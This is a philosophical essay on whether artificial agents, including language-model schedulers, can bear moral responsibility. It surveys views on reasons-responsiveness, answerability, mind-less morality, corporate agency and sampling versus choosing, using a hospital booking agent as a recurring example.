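# Can Artificial Agents Be Morally Responsible? Reasons, Explanation and Emotion

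## What moral agency and moral responsibility are

Moral responsibility is the relation between an agent and an act that makes it appropriate to praise or blame the agent for the act. Normal adults are responsible for much of what they do, but on the usual view very young children and other animals are not. For a long time philosophers studied responsibility mainly through free will, asking whether anyone could be responsible if earlier events fix later ones. Software that makes decisions without a person directing each step has raised the question of whether something other than a human being could be responsible. The usual answer is no. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, calls that answer "almost a foregone conclusion" before arguing against it, and gives two common reasons for it, which are that robots lack consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts that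 are about something) or empathy, and that holding a robot to account looks senseless.

Suppose a hospital lets a software agent run its operating schedule. The agent postpones a woman's operation to make room for another patient, and the delay harms her. We can ask whether the software acted wrongly or the harm was only a misfortune, whether she could ask the software why it postponed her operation and get a real answer, and whether she could fairly blame it. These questions can have different answers. Someone might think that the software acted wrongly and still find resenting it absurd.

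### Agents, patients and kinds of responsibility

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that events merely happen to. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense, for any program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on those surroundings without step-by-step direction. The booking software was built to be an agent in that sense. A moral agent is a being whose actions others can judge right or wrong as its own, so they can hold it to moral demands. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong. The woman waiting for surgery is both. A newborn is only a moral patient, because others can wrong it but it cannot wrong them.

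Machines may be the reverse case, in that they might owe people something without being owed anything in return. The philosopher Christian List, whose view Gogoshin summarises, sees no reason in principle why an artificial system could not be responsible for what it does. But he thinks the artificial agents people can now build lack phenomenal consciousness, meaning that there is nothing it is like to be them, and that such consciousness is what makes a being matter for its own sake.

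The word "responsible" has more senses to distinguish than "agent" does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy has separate headings for being a responsible agent at all, answering for past conduct, having the duties that come with a role, and responsibility as a virtue. A contract that makes the software "responsible for the schedule" only gives it a role. The woman's complaint is about past conduct, and even within that sense, three relations are easy to confuse.

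Causal responsibility is just bringing something about. The software has it if moving the booking led to the harm, as a storm would if it had closed the operating theatre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame for it. Legal responsibility depends on a jurisdiction's rules, some of which make an organisation pay whether or not anyone in it meant or foresaw the harm. The hospital might owe the woman compensation even if every employee behaved well. Moral responsibility does not depend on any statute and requires more than a causal link. The agent must have certain capacities, and the act must arise from them in the right way.

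### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The agent must have had enough control over the act, and must have known enough about it and its consequences. Most writers treat each condition as necessary and the two together as sufficient.

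The first condition is knowledge. If the woman's latest scan had not reached the system, a human scheduler who moved her would have an excuse, unless the scheduler ought to have checked. An engineer can look up whether the software had the scan as an input, but it is much less clear whether having that input amounts to knowing that a delay would hurt her. A thermostat has the room's temperature as an input, and few people would say that it knows the room is cold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* defines the knowledge condition loosely, using "epistemic" to mean no more than "cognitive" or "intellectual", but this does not settle whether stored data is enough.

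Her injury is also one step further from the software than the booking is. Carolina Sartorio holds that an agent who is responsible for one thing, which causes another, is also responsible for the other if the right epistemic conditions hold. So the software could be responsible for the injury by this route only if it were already responsible for moving the booking, and either was aware of the likely result or could and should have been. To say that it should have been aware is already to assume that people can demand foresight from it.

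Control is harder to define. On one reading, it means that the agent could have done otherwise. A program that always returns the same output for the same input could not have, in one clear sense, because its code and input made the postponement inevitable. But if determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature fix everything that follows, so in that sense the surgeon could not have done otherwise either. This reading therefore gives about as much reason to doubt that people have control as to doubt that machines do.

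Harry Frankfurt tried in 1969 to show that moral responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise. In his example, Jones is considering some act that Black wants him to do. Black stands ready to interfere with Jones's deliberation if Jones shows signs of deciding against it. Jones shows none and does it on his own. He could not have done otherwise, because Black would have stepped in, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black can tell in advance what Jones will decide. If some sign causally guarantees what Jones will do, then people who think determinism rules out responsibility will deny that he is responsible. If no such sign exists, perhaps Jones could have done otherwise.

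That dispute is still open, but it led many philosophers to ask whether the process that actually produced the act was reasons-responsive, meaning able to recognise reasons and to produce a different act when the reasons differ. A person under hypnosis does not meet this condition because he would do the same whatever reasons there were. We can test the booking agent in the same way by asking whether it would have left her slot alone if her file had marked her as urgent. Plenty of software passes some tests of this kind, so the control condition, read this way, does not obviously exclude machines. It is a further question whether passing them amounts to responding to reasons *as* reasons.

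### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Even an agent with control and knowledge may not be responsible in every sense. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that moral practice contains three conceptions of responsibility, which other theories had conflated or left out. His later book, *Responsibility From the Margins*, develops the idea by considering people about whom most of us have mixed feelings, such as psychopaths or people with dementia, who seem responsible in some ways but not others.

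An agent is responsible for an act in the attributability sense when the act expresses the agent's character or values. Shoemaker's example is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her devotion shows what sort of person she is, and others may admire or deplore it. Shoemaker thinks it would be pointless to demand that she justify her devotion, because it never rested on reasons.

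Answerability is the sense of responsibility in which one can ask an agent to justify an act by the judgments behind it. For example, Martha has hinted for years at what she would like for her wedding anniversary, but every year her husband George buys carnations, the flowers she likes least. She is disappointed in him and can ask what he was thinking. In *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker makes the demand comparative by asking, "Why did you F instead of not-F?" (quoted in Talbert's 2016 review of the same title). An answerable agent must therefore be able to see the reasons against the act as well as the reasons for it. The booking agent would need to be able to treat the woman's pain as a reason to leave her where she was.

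An agent is responsible in the sense of accountability when people can fairly blame or sanction it for how it regarded others. For example, a different George has been having several affairs, and Martha finds the evidence and swings a golf club at him. She is angry at how little she mattered to him, and she demands that he acknowledge this. On Shoemaker's account, George is a fitting target for her anger only because he is capable of empathy, meaning that he can take up her point of view or feel something of what she feels.

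A person can be responsible in one sense but not in another. According to Talbert's account of the book, psychopaths may merit disdain for their cruelty, but anger at them is out of place because they cannot grasp the demand that anger expresses. With some adults with mild intellectual disabilities, it may be fair to demand that they feel what they have done, but less fair to criticise their judgment. According to Gogoshin, Daniel Tigard extends this view to machines and holds that an artificial agent with any one of the relevant features is responsible in that respect. The booking agent, for example, might have a settled tendency to put throughput before individual patients, which looks a little like a character, but have no regard for anyone.

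Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker, thinks that there is only one kind of moral responsibility, answerability. She points out that obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a sufferer does, so if explaining conduct were enough for responsibility, the sufferer would be responsible for it. Yet people stop calling her a coward for staying indoors once they learn that she is ill and cannot answer for her fear. Smith also doubts the example of the devoted mother. A woman who gave up the same son at birth would presumably not feel that devotion, which suggests that the mother's devotion does respond to reasons, namely her history with her son. Smith concedes that such examples will not settle the matter.

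She objects to a separate category of accountability by imagining that Martha loses patience over the carnations one year and shouts at George. He is the same man doing the same thing, so Martha's anger cannot have changed the kind of responsibility he bears. This objection works well against the anniversary example, but it seems to weaken the later version of Shoemaker's view only slightly, because in that version accountability depends on George's capacity for empathy and not on how Martha reacts.

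On Shoemaker's view, a machine could be responsible in part. Smith's view implies that a machine must be able to answer for its judgments to be responsible at all, and that one that can do so meets the basic condition for every form of moral criticism, with no further test of empathy. Smith also distinguishes asking "why?" to request a cause from asking it to request a justification. "Why are you so short?" can at most request a cause, because nobody's height reflects a judgment that they could defend. The same may or may not be true of the woman's question to the software, "why did you postpone me?"

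Martha's fury is one of what P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes: resentment, gratitude, guilt and similar responses to the good or ill will that people show one another. His 1962 essay based an account of responsibility on these attitudes. An accident may injure someone as badly as an act of contempt, but ordinarily only the contempt warrants resentment. Resentment can also be misplaced in two ways. An *excuse* shows that the agent did not disregard anyone on this occasion, as when the scan never arrived. An *exemption* shows that people cannot reasonably demand regard from the agent at all, as with a small child. Those who deny that machines can be responsible are claiming an exemption for them. A long record of sensible bookings would therefore not answer their objection, just as a week of good behaviour does not make a toddler a moral agent.

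### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Much of the writing on machines uses a different scale, which the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006 and which sorts agents by how much ethics goes on inside them. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, restates it with examples:

- *Ethical impact agents* have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one. So were the robotic camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduced the need for enslaved boys to ride.
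- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into their design. Cash machines that check the balance and aircraft alarms that warn of the ground are examples.
- *Explicit ethical agents* can identify and process ethical information about varied situations, and can work out a resolution when principles conflict. Moor's examples came from fiction, chiefly Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act.
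- *Full ethical agents* make ethical judgments across a wide range of situations and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

The booking agent is at least an ethical impact agent. If it had a hard limit on how long any patient may wait, it would also be an implicit ethical agent. If it weighs the woman's need against the other patient's and reaches a view about who should go first, it is at least a candidate for an explicit ethical agent, which Moor still regarded as futuristic in 2007.

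Robohub's *how ethical is your ethical robot* summarises the 2006 paper as also requiring justification, describing full agents as machines that make explicit moral judgments "and justify them". Moor himself, writing a year later, says only that full agents "in many cases can provide some justification". In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, a popular version from 2009, he proposes asking explicit ethical robots for justifications too, as the most credible test of whether they decide well. So a machine could pass that test and still fall short of full agency on his scale because it lacked consciousness or free will.

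Moor thought robot ethics could proceed without settling whether machines ever reach the top of his scale. If a robot below that level malfunctions, people can hold it causally responsible and repair it. In *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, Wandmacher (2016) objects to the scale and argues that the "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. That is easy to accept for the watch and the cash machine, but harder for a program that produces what reads like a moral argument.

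### How a language model produces an answer

Programs of that last sort are now common, and they work very differently from the software Moor had in mind when he described cash machines. In a rule-based scheduler, a programmer has written a rule that moves a patient to the next free slot if her urgency score is below some number and a more urgent case needs the theatre. Anyone who can read the code can find the line that moved her. A large language model ("model" for short) is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. Engineers first train it to predict text and then train it further to answer, reason and act. The network takes all the text so far, such as the woman's file and the hospital's instructions, and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until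 the answer is complete. If the answer contains a command to the booking system, the surrounding software carries it out.

Many models also write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning text that comes before the answer. This text becomes part of the input for everything the model writes afterwards, so it can influence the answer, but it is not a record of the network's internal calculations. No programmer coded the policy that moved the woman. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Müller 2020) describes learned systems in general as opaque even to experts, who typically don't know which pattern in the data a system has picked up. Müller adds that nobody expects such a system to explain its reasoning, because that would require far more moral autonomy than people attribute to it. Models now write explanations whenever a user asks, though nobody has established that they have any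 moral autonomy. Whether text in the form of a justification actually justifies anything is a separate question.

### The argument against machine responsibility

Put together, the case for exempting machines runs like this:

1. An agent can be morally responsible only if it can act for reasons, give those reasons to others, and care about them.
2. These capacities rest on human cognitive and emotional architecture.
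3. Machines lack that architecture.
4. So machines cannot be morally responsible.

The wording obscures two gaps in the argument. First, "rest on" in premise 2 might mean only that humans do these things with human brains and feelings. That is true, but the conclusion follows only if nothing could do them any other way. Second, premise 3 covers only what machines lack, and the conclusion is that they cannot be responsible. Without a reason to think that no machine could ever acquire the architecture, the argument shows at most that machines are not responsible now.

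Functionalists reject premise 2. They hold that an entity is a moral agent if it performs the functions of one, whatever it is made of or feels. List's view is close to theirs. According to Gogoshin, List's conditions are the ability to make normative judgments about one's choices and respond correctly to them, access to the relevant information, and enough control to choose between options. List thinks that a company, which has no brain or feelings of its own, can satisfy the judgment condition through its compliance department or ethics committee. But the people on the committee have brains and feelings, so the example does not show that a system with no human architecture anywhere in it could make such judgments. List's conditions also leave out caring, so he rejects that part of premise 1 as well.

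Others object only to premise 1. Shoemaker's pluralism splits up premise 1, since on his view an agent could lack regard for others and still be answerable. Gogoshin thinks the premise requires more than people require of one another. On this view, blame and praise respond to whether someone's behaviour meets moral demands and cannot respond to their inner reasons, so a robot that reliably followed the moral rules would meet the same standard as existing members of the moral community. A related objection from psychology is that if people often do not know why they acted, and give reasons that had nothing to do with it, a strict reading of premise 1 would exempt many of them too.

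Premise 3 has been challenged less, partly because it sounds obvious. It was obvious for rule-based programs. But a language model learns from an enormous quantity of human writing, and anyone who thinks this training reproduces some of the structure of human judgment, including its biases, will accept the premise only with qualifications.

Defenders of the mind-based account, often called the standard view, hold that moral agency requires mental states such as intentions or consciousness. They generally accept the conclusion about present machines, but they need not accept premise 2 as it stands. They require a mind, and a conscious machine very unlike a human could in principle have one. Sceptics about desert, such as Derk Pereboom, accept the conclusion without needing any of the premises. They hold that nobody has the kind of free will that deserved blame requires, so on their view neither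 the booking agent nor the surgeon can deserve blame.

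## Whether a moral agent needs a mind

Functionalists had a detailed theory of machine moral agency long before language models existed. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) defended "mind-less morality", the view that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. They added that such an agent need not be responsible for anything, which makes their claim much weaker than it first sounds.

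### Levels of abstraction and the three criteria

Floridi and Sanders think that arguments about what counts as an agent make no progress because people do not say at what level of detail they are describing the thing. They call this a *level of abstraction* and define it as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a definite range of values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. People can describe the same software correctly at different levels. A patient dealing with the booking agent might observe only the letters it sends, while a manager observes waiting times and how full the theatres are, and an engineer observes the code and the stored data.

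At any level, a system has states, which are the values of its observables at a given moment, and rules by which it moves from one state to another. It is an agent at that level if it meets three criteria there:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its surroundings act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its state without an outside prompt.
- *Adaptability*: its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

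Autonomy in this sense requires only two states and an unprompted move between them. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan borrow the criteria but read more into them. For them, an autonomous moral machine makes ethical judgments on its own, which assumes that it makes judgments at all.

The level matters because the same system can count as an agent at one level and not at another. In 1961 Donald Michie described a machine, built out of matchboxes, that learns noughts and crosses. It has a box for each of some 300 positions, and each box holds coloured beads that stand for the possible moves. The operator chooses the machine's move by drawing a bead at random. If the machine loses, the operator removes the bead for each move it made. After a draw the operator doubles those beads, and after a win quadruples them. Eventually the machine stops losing. Someone who watches a single game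 cannot see any learning. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees the strategy change, so at that level the machine meets all three criteria. But someone who can also look inside the boxes sees one unchanging procedure for drawing beads and updating the boxes, so at that level the machine is not adaptive and therefore not an agent.

The same thing happens with more familiar cases:

| | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptive |
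|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary thermostat | Yes: it reads the temperature and switches the heating | No: it responds only to the temperature and the setting | No: its rule stays the same |
| Booking agent, as hospital staff see it | Yes: it receives referrals and issues bookings | Yes, if it reorders the list overnight with no new request | Yes, if past cancellations change how it fills slots |
| Booking agent, as an engineer with full access sees it | Yes | Yes, if an internal clock starts the overnight run | No: an unchanging program updates stored data |
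| Adult human being, as other people see her | Yes | Yes | Yes: experience changes how she decides |

If a language model runs the schedule, its parameters usually stay fixed while it is in use. Staff may still see its behavior change, because it saves notes on earlier cases and processes them before each decision, but the engineer sees the same network receiving a longer text.

A person, like the matchboxes, may fail the third criterion when described in enough detail. Suppose a neuroscientist could observe every cell in the surgeon's brain and knew the laws by which the cells change. The surgeon's colleagues would say that a bad outcome had changed how she decides. The neuroscientist would see one set of laws altering the connections between cells, and at that level the surgeon would fail the criterion. Floridi and Sanders leave open whether science could ever describe a person so completely.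 They also deny that all levels are equally good, since some are more informative or explain more. But they judge software at the user's level because users today normally cannot inspect the code. This seems like the wrong sort of reason, because whether the booking agent acted wrongly should not depend on whether the hospital paid for access to the source code.

*Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, a critical chapter on this method, describes moral agents on this account as systems viewed through a particular level of abstraction. That is acceptable for deciding which description is useful, but harder to accept for deciding whom or what people may blame.

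### The threshold, and being the source of an act

Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as any agent capable of "morally qualifiable" actions, meaning actions that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two entities, H and W, working in a hospital. Both monitor patients, make flexible decisions and learn from earlier treatments. H kills a patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is artificial, but an observer at this level cannot tell which is which. They argue that anyone who counts one as a moral agent must therefore count the other.

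The example is persuasive because the observer cannot detect intentions. If intentions matter to moral agency, the observer lacks some of the relevant facts, so it is no surprise that H and W look alike. Floridi and Sanders reply that nobody has direct access to another agent's mental states. That is true, but people regularly find out what others intended by indirect means, such as asking them, checking what they knew, or seeing what they do when a plan fails.

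The next step is to say when a moral agent is good or evil. Floridi and Sanders propose a *threshold*. Take a function $f$ of the observables $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and a tolerance $\tau$ that people have agreed on. The agent is morally good if

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) \le \tau$$

holds at all times, and evil if some action of its breaks the limit. For an email filter, $f$ could be the percentage of messages it sorts wrongly. For the booking agent, it could be the longest time that any patient has waited beyond the date her doctor recommended. If the tolerance is seven days and the woman waits twelve, the agent has crossed the threshold.

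This gives engineers something to measure, but people choose both the function and the tolerance, and the software doesn't have to understand either. Engineers can therefore use the threshold to check whether the software meets the hospital's standard, but not whether it has a standard of its own. The threshold is also severe, because nearly every surgeon would count as evil if a single breach makes an agent evil and the tolerance is that no mistake ever harms a patient.

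The theory avoids absurdity because it does not take evil to imply blame. Floridi and Sanders call an agent "accountable" for something good or bad if the agent is its source. This requires much less than accountability in Shoemaker's sense, which concerns fair blame. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent must also have the right intentional states to be *responsible*. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, so he was the source of those evils but not responsible for them. A search-and-rescue dog is the source of a good act when it finds someone under the snow, though for the dog it is a game.

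They grant that it would be ridiculous to scold software. Instead, they recommend monitoring and modifying a harmful program, disconnecting it, or deleting it. They would therefore tell the woman that the booking agent is the source of her injury and that the hospital should repair it or switch it off, but that resenting it makes no sense. Someone who exempts machines from responsibility can accept all of this and would object only to the word "moral".

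### Johnson on intending and Himma on consciousness

In *Computer systems* (2006), Johnson argues that computers are "moral entities" but not moral agents. She takes five conditions for action from the philosophical literature. First, an agent has an internal mental state made up of beliefs, desires and an "intending to act". Second, the agent does something outwardly. Third, the internal state causes the outward event. Fourth, the event affects the world, and fifth, the effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm. The booking agent meets the last four. Its internal states cause it to send a command, the command postpones the woman's operation, and the delay harms her. Johnson thinks it fails the first because it has no mental states, and would have no "intending to act" even if people stretched the word "mental" to cover its data.

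Johnson explains intending with an example. John believes that Mary is about to do something reprehensible, wants to stop her, sees a gun and shoots. Jack has the same beliefs and desires, and a gun within reach, but does nothing. In her view, the difference is that John formed an intending to act out of his freedom. She admits that this makes human action "somewhat mysterious", but thinks morality would be incoherent without it.

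Some computer programs are unpredictable too, but Johnson argues that we cannot know whether their unpredictability is like ours in the way that matters morally. This seems to undercut her conclusion that computers "are not and can never be" moral agents. If we cannot tell whether a machine has the relevant kind of freedom, we do not know whether it can be a moral agent. The example is also less helpful than it looks. John shot and Jack did not, and attributing that difference to John's freedom names it without explaining it.

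Johnson's second argument does not depend on freedom. She says that artefacts have a kind of intentionality because their designers have built them to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Suppose a child steps on a landmine years after a war and dies. The mine went off without any further action by its designers or the soldiers who buried it, but treating it like a falling rock would leave out their part in the death. Designer, artefact and user acted together, and she thinks the same is true of a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them, and gets better at it as it goes. Its designer and user may not know exactly what it will do, but that only means they are taking a risk with other people's safety. For the same reason, she rejects any level of abstraction that separates a machine's behaviour from the people who make and use it.

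This is a good argument against excusing the hospital. Whoever bought the booking agent and gave it control of the schedule is partly responsible for the woman's injury, and would be even if the software were also a moral agent. But the argument does not rule out that the software is one. Two people can both be responsible for one harm, so a designer's responsibility does not by itself rule out the machine's. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) asks whether a program that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible. Johnson would say no, since the program learns as its designer programmed it to learn, but that leaves open whether the program is responsible too.

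Himma instead emphasizes consciousness. He says most philosophers accept two conditions as necessary and jointly sufficient for moral agency. One is the capacity to choose one's acts freely, which someone lacks if a drug has made him uncontrollably angry. The other is knowledge of right and wrong, which he breaks down into the abilities to understand concepts such as "obligatory" and "wrong", grasp basic principles such as the one against intentionally harming people, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly in clear cases.

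None of these conditions explicitly requires consciousness. If having the abilities only means performing well, machines already have at least some of them, since a language model can produce the right answers in many clear cases. Himma thinks it reasonable to hold that each ability presupposes consciousness. He argues more specifically that praise, censure and punishment, the responses that go with moral agency, are rational only towards beings that can have conscious states like pride and shame.

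That argument depends on what censure is for. Censuring something that feels nothing is pointless if the purpose is to make a wrongdoer feel the wrong, but it might work if the purpose is to change future conduct or to state publicly that a demand was broken. Himma thinks a conscious machine with the two capacities could be a moral agent. Carissa Véliz requires something more specific, sentience, which is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad.

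### Companies as a test case

People already hold companies responsible, even though companies have no feelings. If a chemical company poisons a river to save money, the public blames the company, and often goes on blaming it after the managers have left. Christian List developed his conditions for responsible agency with Philip Pettit in a 2011 book on such groups. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes their definition of an agent as a system that represents how things are, has states that specify how things should be, and acts when the two do not match. For an agent to be responsible, List and Pettit also require that it face a choice between something good and something bad, and that it have the normative judgment, information and control already described.

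A group such as a company can reach a judgment that most of its members reject. Suppose a hospital committee of three will postpone an operation if, and only if, the delay is medically safe and another patient needs the theatre more. Ann thinks both things are true. Bilal thinks the delay is safe but the other patient's need is no greater. Carla thinks the other patient's need is greater but the delay is unsafe. A majority therefore accepts each condition, but only Ann accepts both, so Bilal and Carla oppose postponing. If the committee votes on each condition separately and draws its conclusion from the results, it will postpone the operation against the view of most of its members. The decision still depends entirely on what the members think, but explaining it requires looking at the committee's procedure as well as its members' views.

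Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, asks whether machines can be responsible if companies can. His conditions for responsibility are slightly different. The agent must control the act, intend it, and know what harm is and that the act will cause it. Companies meet these conditions through their structure. Committees compare options and choose, budgets and plans set aims, and employees write policies that define what counts as harm. An intelligent machine looks similar in many respects. It too is a non-human thing that people create for a purpose, and it works out for itself how best to achieve that purpose.

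But Courtenage thinks the parallel fails on control, because designers determine the beliefs and desires on which a machine's choices rest. The machine is therefore like a victim of covert manipulation, who may choose what she wants but whom we normally excuse because someone else arranged for her to want it. Companies have designers too, but Courtenage thinks this doesn't excuse them, because their choices depend on human members who can choose freely. He allows one exception for machines, when the design is so abstract and general that its influence falls below some threshold.

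This is a better reason for treating companies and machines differently than the fact that companies contain people, but it is not clear which machines it excludes. The designer of a rule-based scheduler writes its priorities directly. Most of a language model's dispositions instead come from training on text that millions of people produced, and from further training in which engineers reinforced some behaviour and discouraged other behaviour. Whether this counts as weak design depends on where the threshold lies, and Courtenage admits that it may be impossible to formulate one. People's values also come partly from parents and teachers who meant to instil them, and nobody excuses adults on that ground alone. Anyone making this argument therefore has to explain why training resembles manipulation more than upbringing. Perhaps a developer can select a machine's aims much more precisely than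 a parent can select a child's. If so, the excuse comes in degrees and is weaker for some machines than for others.

Dai raises a different doubt, that a system may represent moral judgments in detail but be unable to act on them, and so lack the control that List and Pettit require. A chatbot that advises against a delay cannot stop it. The booking agent has more control because its commands reschedule operations. It would lose that control if the surrounding software forced it to fill every slot regardless of what it concluded about the patients.

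Companies pose a more general problem for the mind-based account. A company feels no shame, and it probably doesn't form intentions the way John did. Defenders of the account can reply that talk of a guilty company is shorthand for talk about its members, or that a company relies on its members' minds. The first reply leaves the company with no responsibility beyond that of its members. The second implies that an agent can be responsible through mental states that are not strictly its own. Neither reply helps the booking agent much, because it has no members.

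### Keshet's argument about language models

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, applies the mind-based account to systems that generate text by predicting the next piece of it. In outline, he argues:

1. Only a being with "commitment-bearing agency", one that can commit itself to what it does, can be morally responsible.
2. A being can commit itself only if its intentionality is intrinsic and it is capable of self-attributed action.
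3. A being that meets these conditions has the kind of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Language models lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot attribute actions to themselves, so they lack free will of this kind.
5. So language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet defines a commitment as a stance that the agent can answer for, justify or repudiate. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action, however bad, while someone who knocks a child over during an epileptic seizure has not. This first premise is close to Smith's view that responsibility is answerability, and many philosophers who disagree about machines could accept it.

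The second premise contains most of the theory. Keshet distinguishes two forms of intentionality, or aboutness, by where the meaning comes from. When a woman thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought has intrinsic intentionality because it means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C has derived intentionality, since it is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the number is wrong, the thermometer is broken rather than mistaken. Self-attributed action means taking an act as one's own. A person who promises to visit a friend understands herself as bound to do it, and can later recognise if she has failed.

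The third premise separates Keshet from Johnson. Keshet thinks that freedom consists in acting for reasons and owning what one does, and that it does not require any gap in the chain of causes. On his view, a machine would not lack free will merely because it runs on deterministic hardware.

#### Sampling and choice

The fourth premise is the contested one. Keshet supports it partly by describing how these systems produce text. At each step the network gives every candidate word or piece of a word a score $z_i$, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

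$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the "temperature", which whoever runs the model can set. Suppose the booking agent has only two candidates, "postpone" with a score of 2 and "keep" with a score of 0. It postpones with a probability of about 0.88 at a temperature of 1 and about 0.73 at a temperature of 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability approaches 1. So at most temperatures the same file can lead to different decisions on different runs, and someone might take this for choosing between alternatives.

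Keshet is right that it is not. A surgeon who rolled a die to decide whom to operate on would not make the decision more her own. But chance enters only after the network has computed the scores. Suppose that marking the woman's file as urgent would have changed them to 0 for "postpone" and 4 for "keep". At a temperature of 1, the agent would then have kept her booking about 98% of the time. The network produces this dependence on her condition, and the facts about sampling neither explain it nor count against it. Keshet draws the same conclusion about one of the sampling methods he lists that involves no chance, because it always takes the highest-scoring candidate. The title of his paper therefore names a mistake that people should avoid, but avoiding it does not establish premise 4.

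#### What "next-token prediction" leaves open

Keshet also supports the premise by arguing that training rewards statistical regularities and does not encode meaning or truth. He says that training gives the model the correct preceding text and never its own output, so it learns without generating anything itself. That describes the first stage of training, but developers now commonly follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and the training strengthens whatever produced the better-scoring ones. This does not give a model commitments, but copying the statistics of human text no longer fully describes how it learned to act.

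A more basic problem is that "next-token prediction" describes only a model's input, its output and what the first stage of training rewards, not what happens in between. Two programs could both predict the next move in noughts and crosses, one by looking up the position in a long list of past games, and the other by keeping track of the board and working out which squares would complete a line. Only the second has states that stand for the board. Similarly, we cannot tell from the fact that the booking agent predicts text whether anything inside it represents the woman's pain, or whether that representation would count against postponing her.

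This reasoning fails because people can be described in the same way. A neuron fires when the signals it receives add up to enough, and some of this is random. The connections between neurons grow stronger or weaker with experience, by rules that can be stated entirely in terms of cells and chemicals. This description also leaves out reasons, commitments and owning one's acts. If leaving them out showed that a system lacked them, no human being could be responsible for anything.

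Keshet replies that intrinsic intentionality may well have a physical basis, so a description of neurons need not mention it. He says we each know from our own case that thoughts mean something to the thinker, but he sees no evidence that a model's states mean anything to the model. This reply is reasonable, but it means the low-level description no longer shows that models lack intrinsic intentionality. Keshet now needs a theory of what gives states their meaning for a subject, and he takes two from earlier philosophers. John Searle argued in 1980 that manipulating symbols by formal rules is never enough for understanding. Stevan Harnad argued in 1990 that symbols need grounding in perception and action, because otherwise each is defined only by other symbols.

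If Harnad is right, a model that received images and sound, or that controlled a body, might acquire what a text-only model lacks. Keshet replies that models with vision and hearing still rely too much on text and describe things that are not there. This is evidence that particular systems are poorly grounded, which better engineering could change. Searle's argument would exclude a program however good its cameras were, but functionalists have never accepted that argument, so it cannot settle the dispute between the two camps.

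#### The replies to functionalism and compatibilism

In an appendix, Keshet responds to the functionalist objection that a state counts as a belief because of its causal role, whatever the system is made of. Keshet replies that functional equivalence in input and output does not show that a system's states are meaningful for it. But functionalists usually define mental states by how they affect one another as well as by input and output, and the two noughts-and-crosses programs differ in how their states affect one another. So the reply works against people who look only at behaviour, but not against functionalists who also consider these internal relations.

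Compatibilists hold that free will can exist even if earlier events determine everything we do, so long as our actions have the right kind of cause. Keshet accepts this and says that models fail even the compatibilist test, because they run on "statistical correlations rather than reasons-responsive control". This contrast is doubtful, because a system that learned from statistics might also be reasons-responsive. Testing can show whether, and how far, it is, as with the file marked urgent. The other half of his compatibilist condition, that an agent regards its actions as its own, is more difficult to test or dismiss.

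His best evidence concerns promises. Keshet notes that a model may generate a statement that people ought to keep promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, and that it cannot reconcile the two or treat either as authoritative. People contradict themselves too, but a person confronted with both statements is under some pressure to give one up, and her friends will expect her to act on the one she keeps. A model that starts every conversation afresh is not under that pressure. This is a fair criticism of many current uses of language models, and it suggests what to look for in a better case. A booking agent with a lasting record of its commitments might tell the woman that it will not move her again, refuse when a manager presses it to do so, and acknowledge the failure if it moved her anyway.

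A functionalist would count that as a commitment, or at least the beginning of one. Keshet presumably would not, because he says that derived intentionality can produce behaviour that people interpret as commitment even though nobody undertakes it from any standpoint. If so, behaviour alone cannot show him that an agent has made a commitment. Yet he also says that designers, deployers, users and institutions remain responsible for these systems, and an institution does not obviously have a standpoint of its own. If he means the people in the institution, he should drop institutions from the list. If he means the institution itself, he already accepts one responsible agent whose intentionality comes from elsewhere.

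### What is left once the definitions are clear

In *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, Behdadi and Munthe (2020) argue that the debate is stuck and conceptually confused because the standard and functionalist camps use different conceptions of moral agency. They propose to stop arguing about the conditions for moral agency and to ask instead how far people should include machines in practices that normally assume it.

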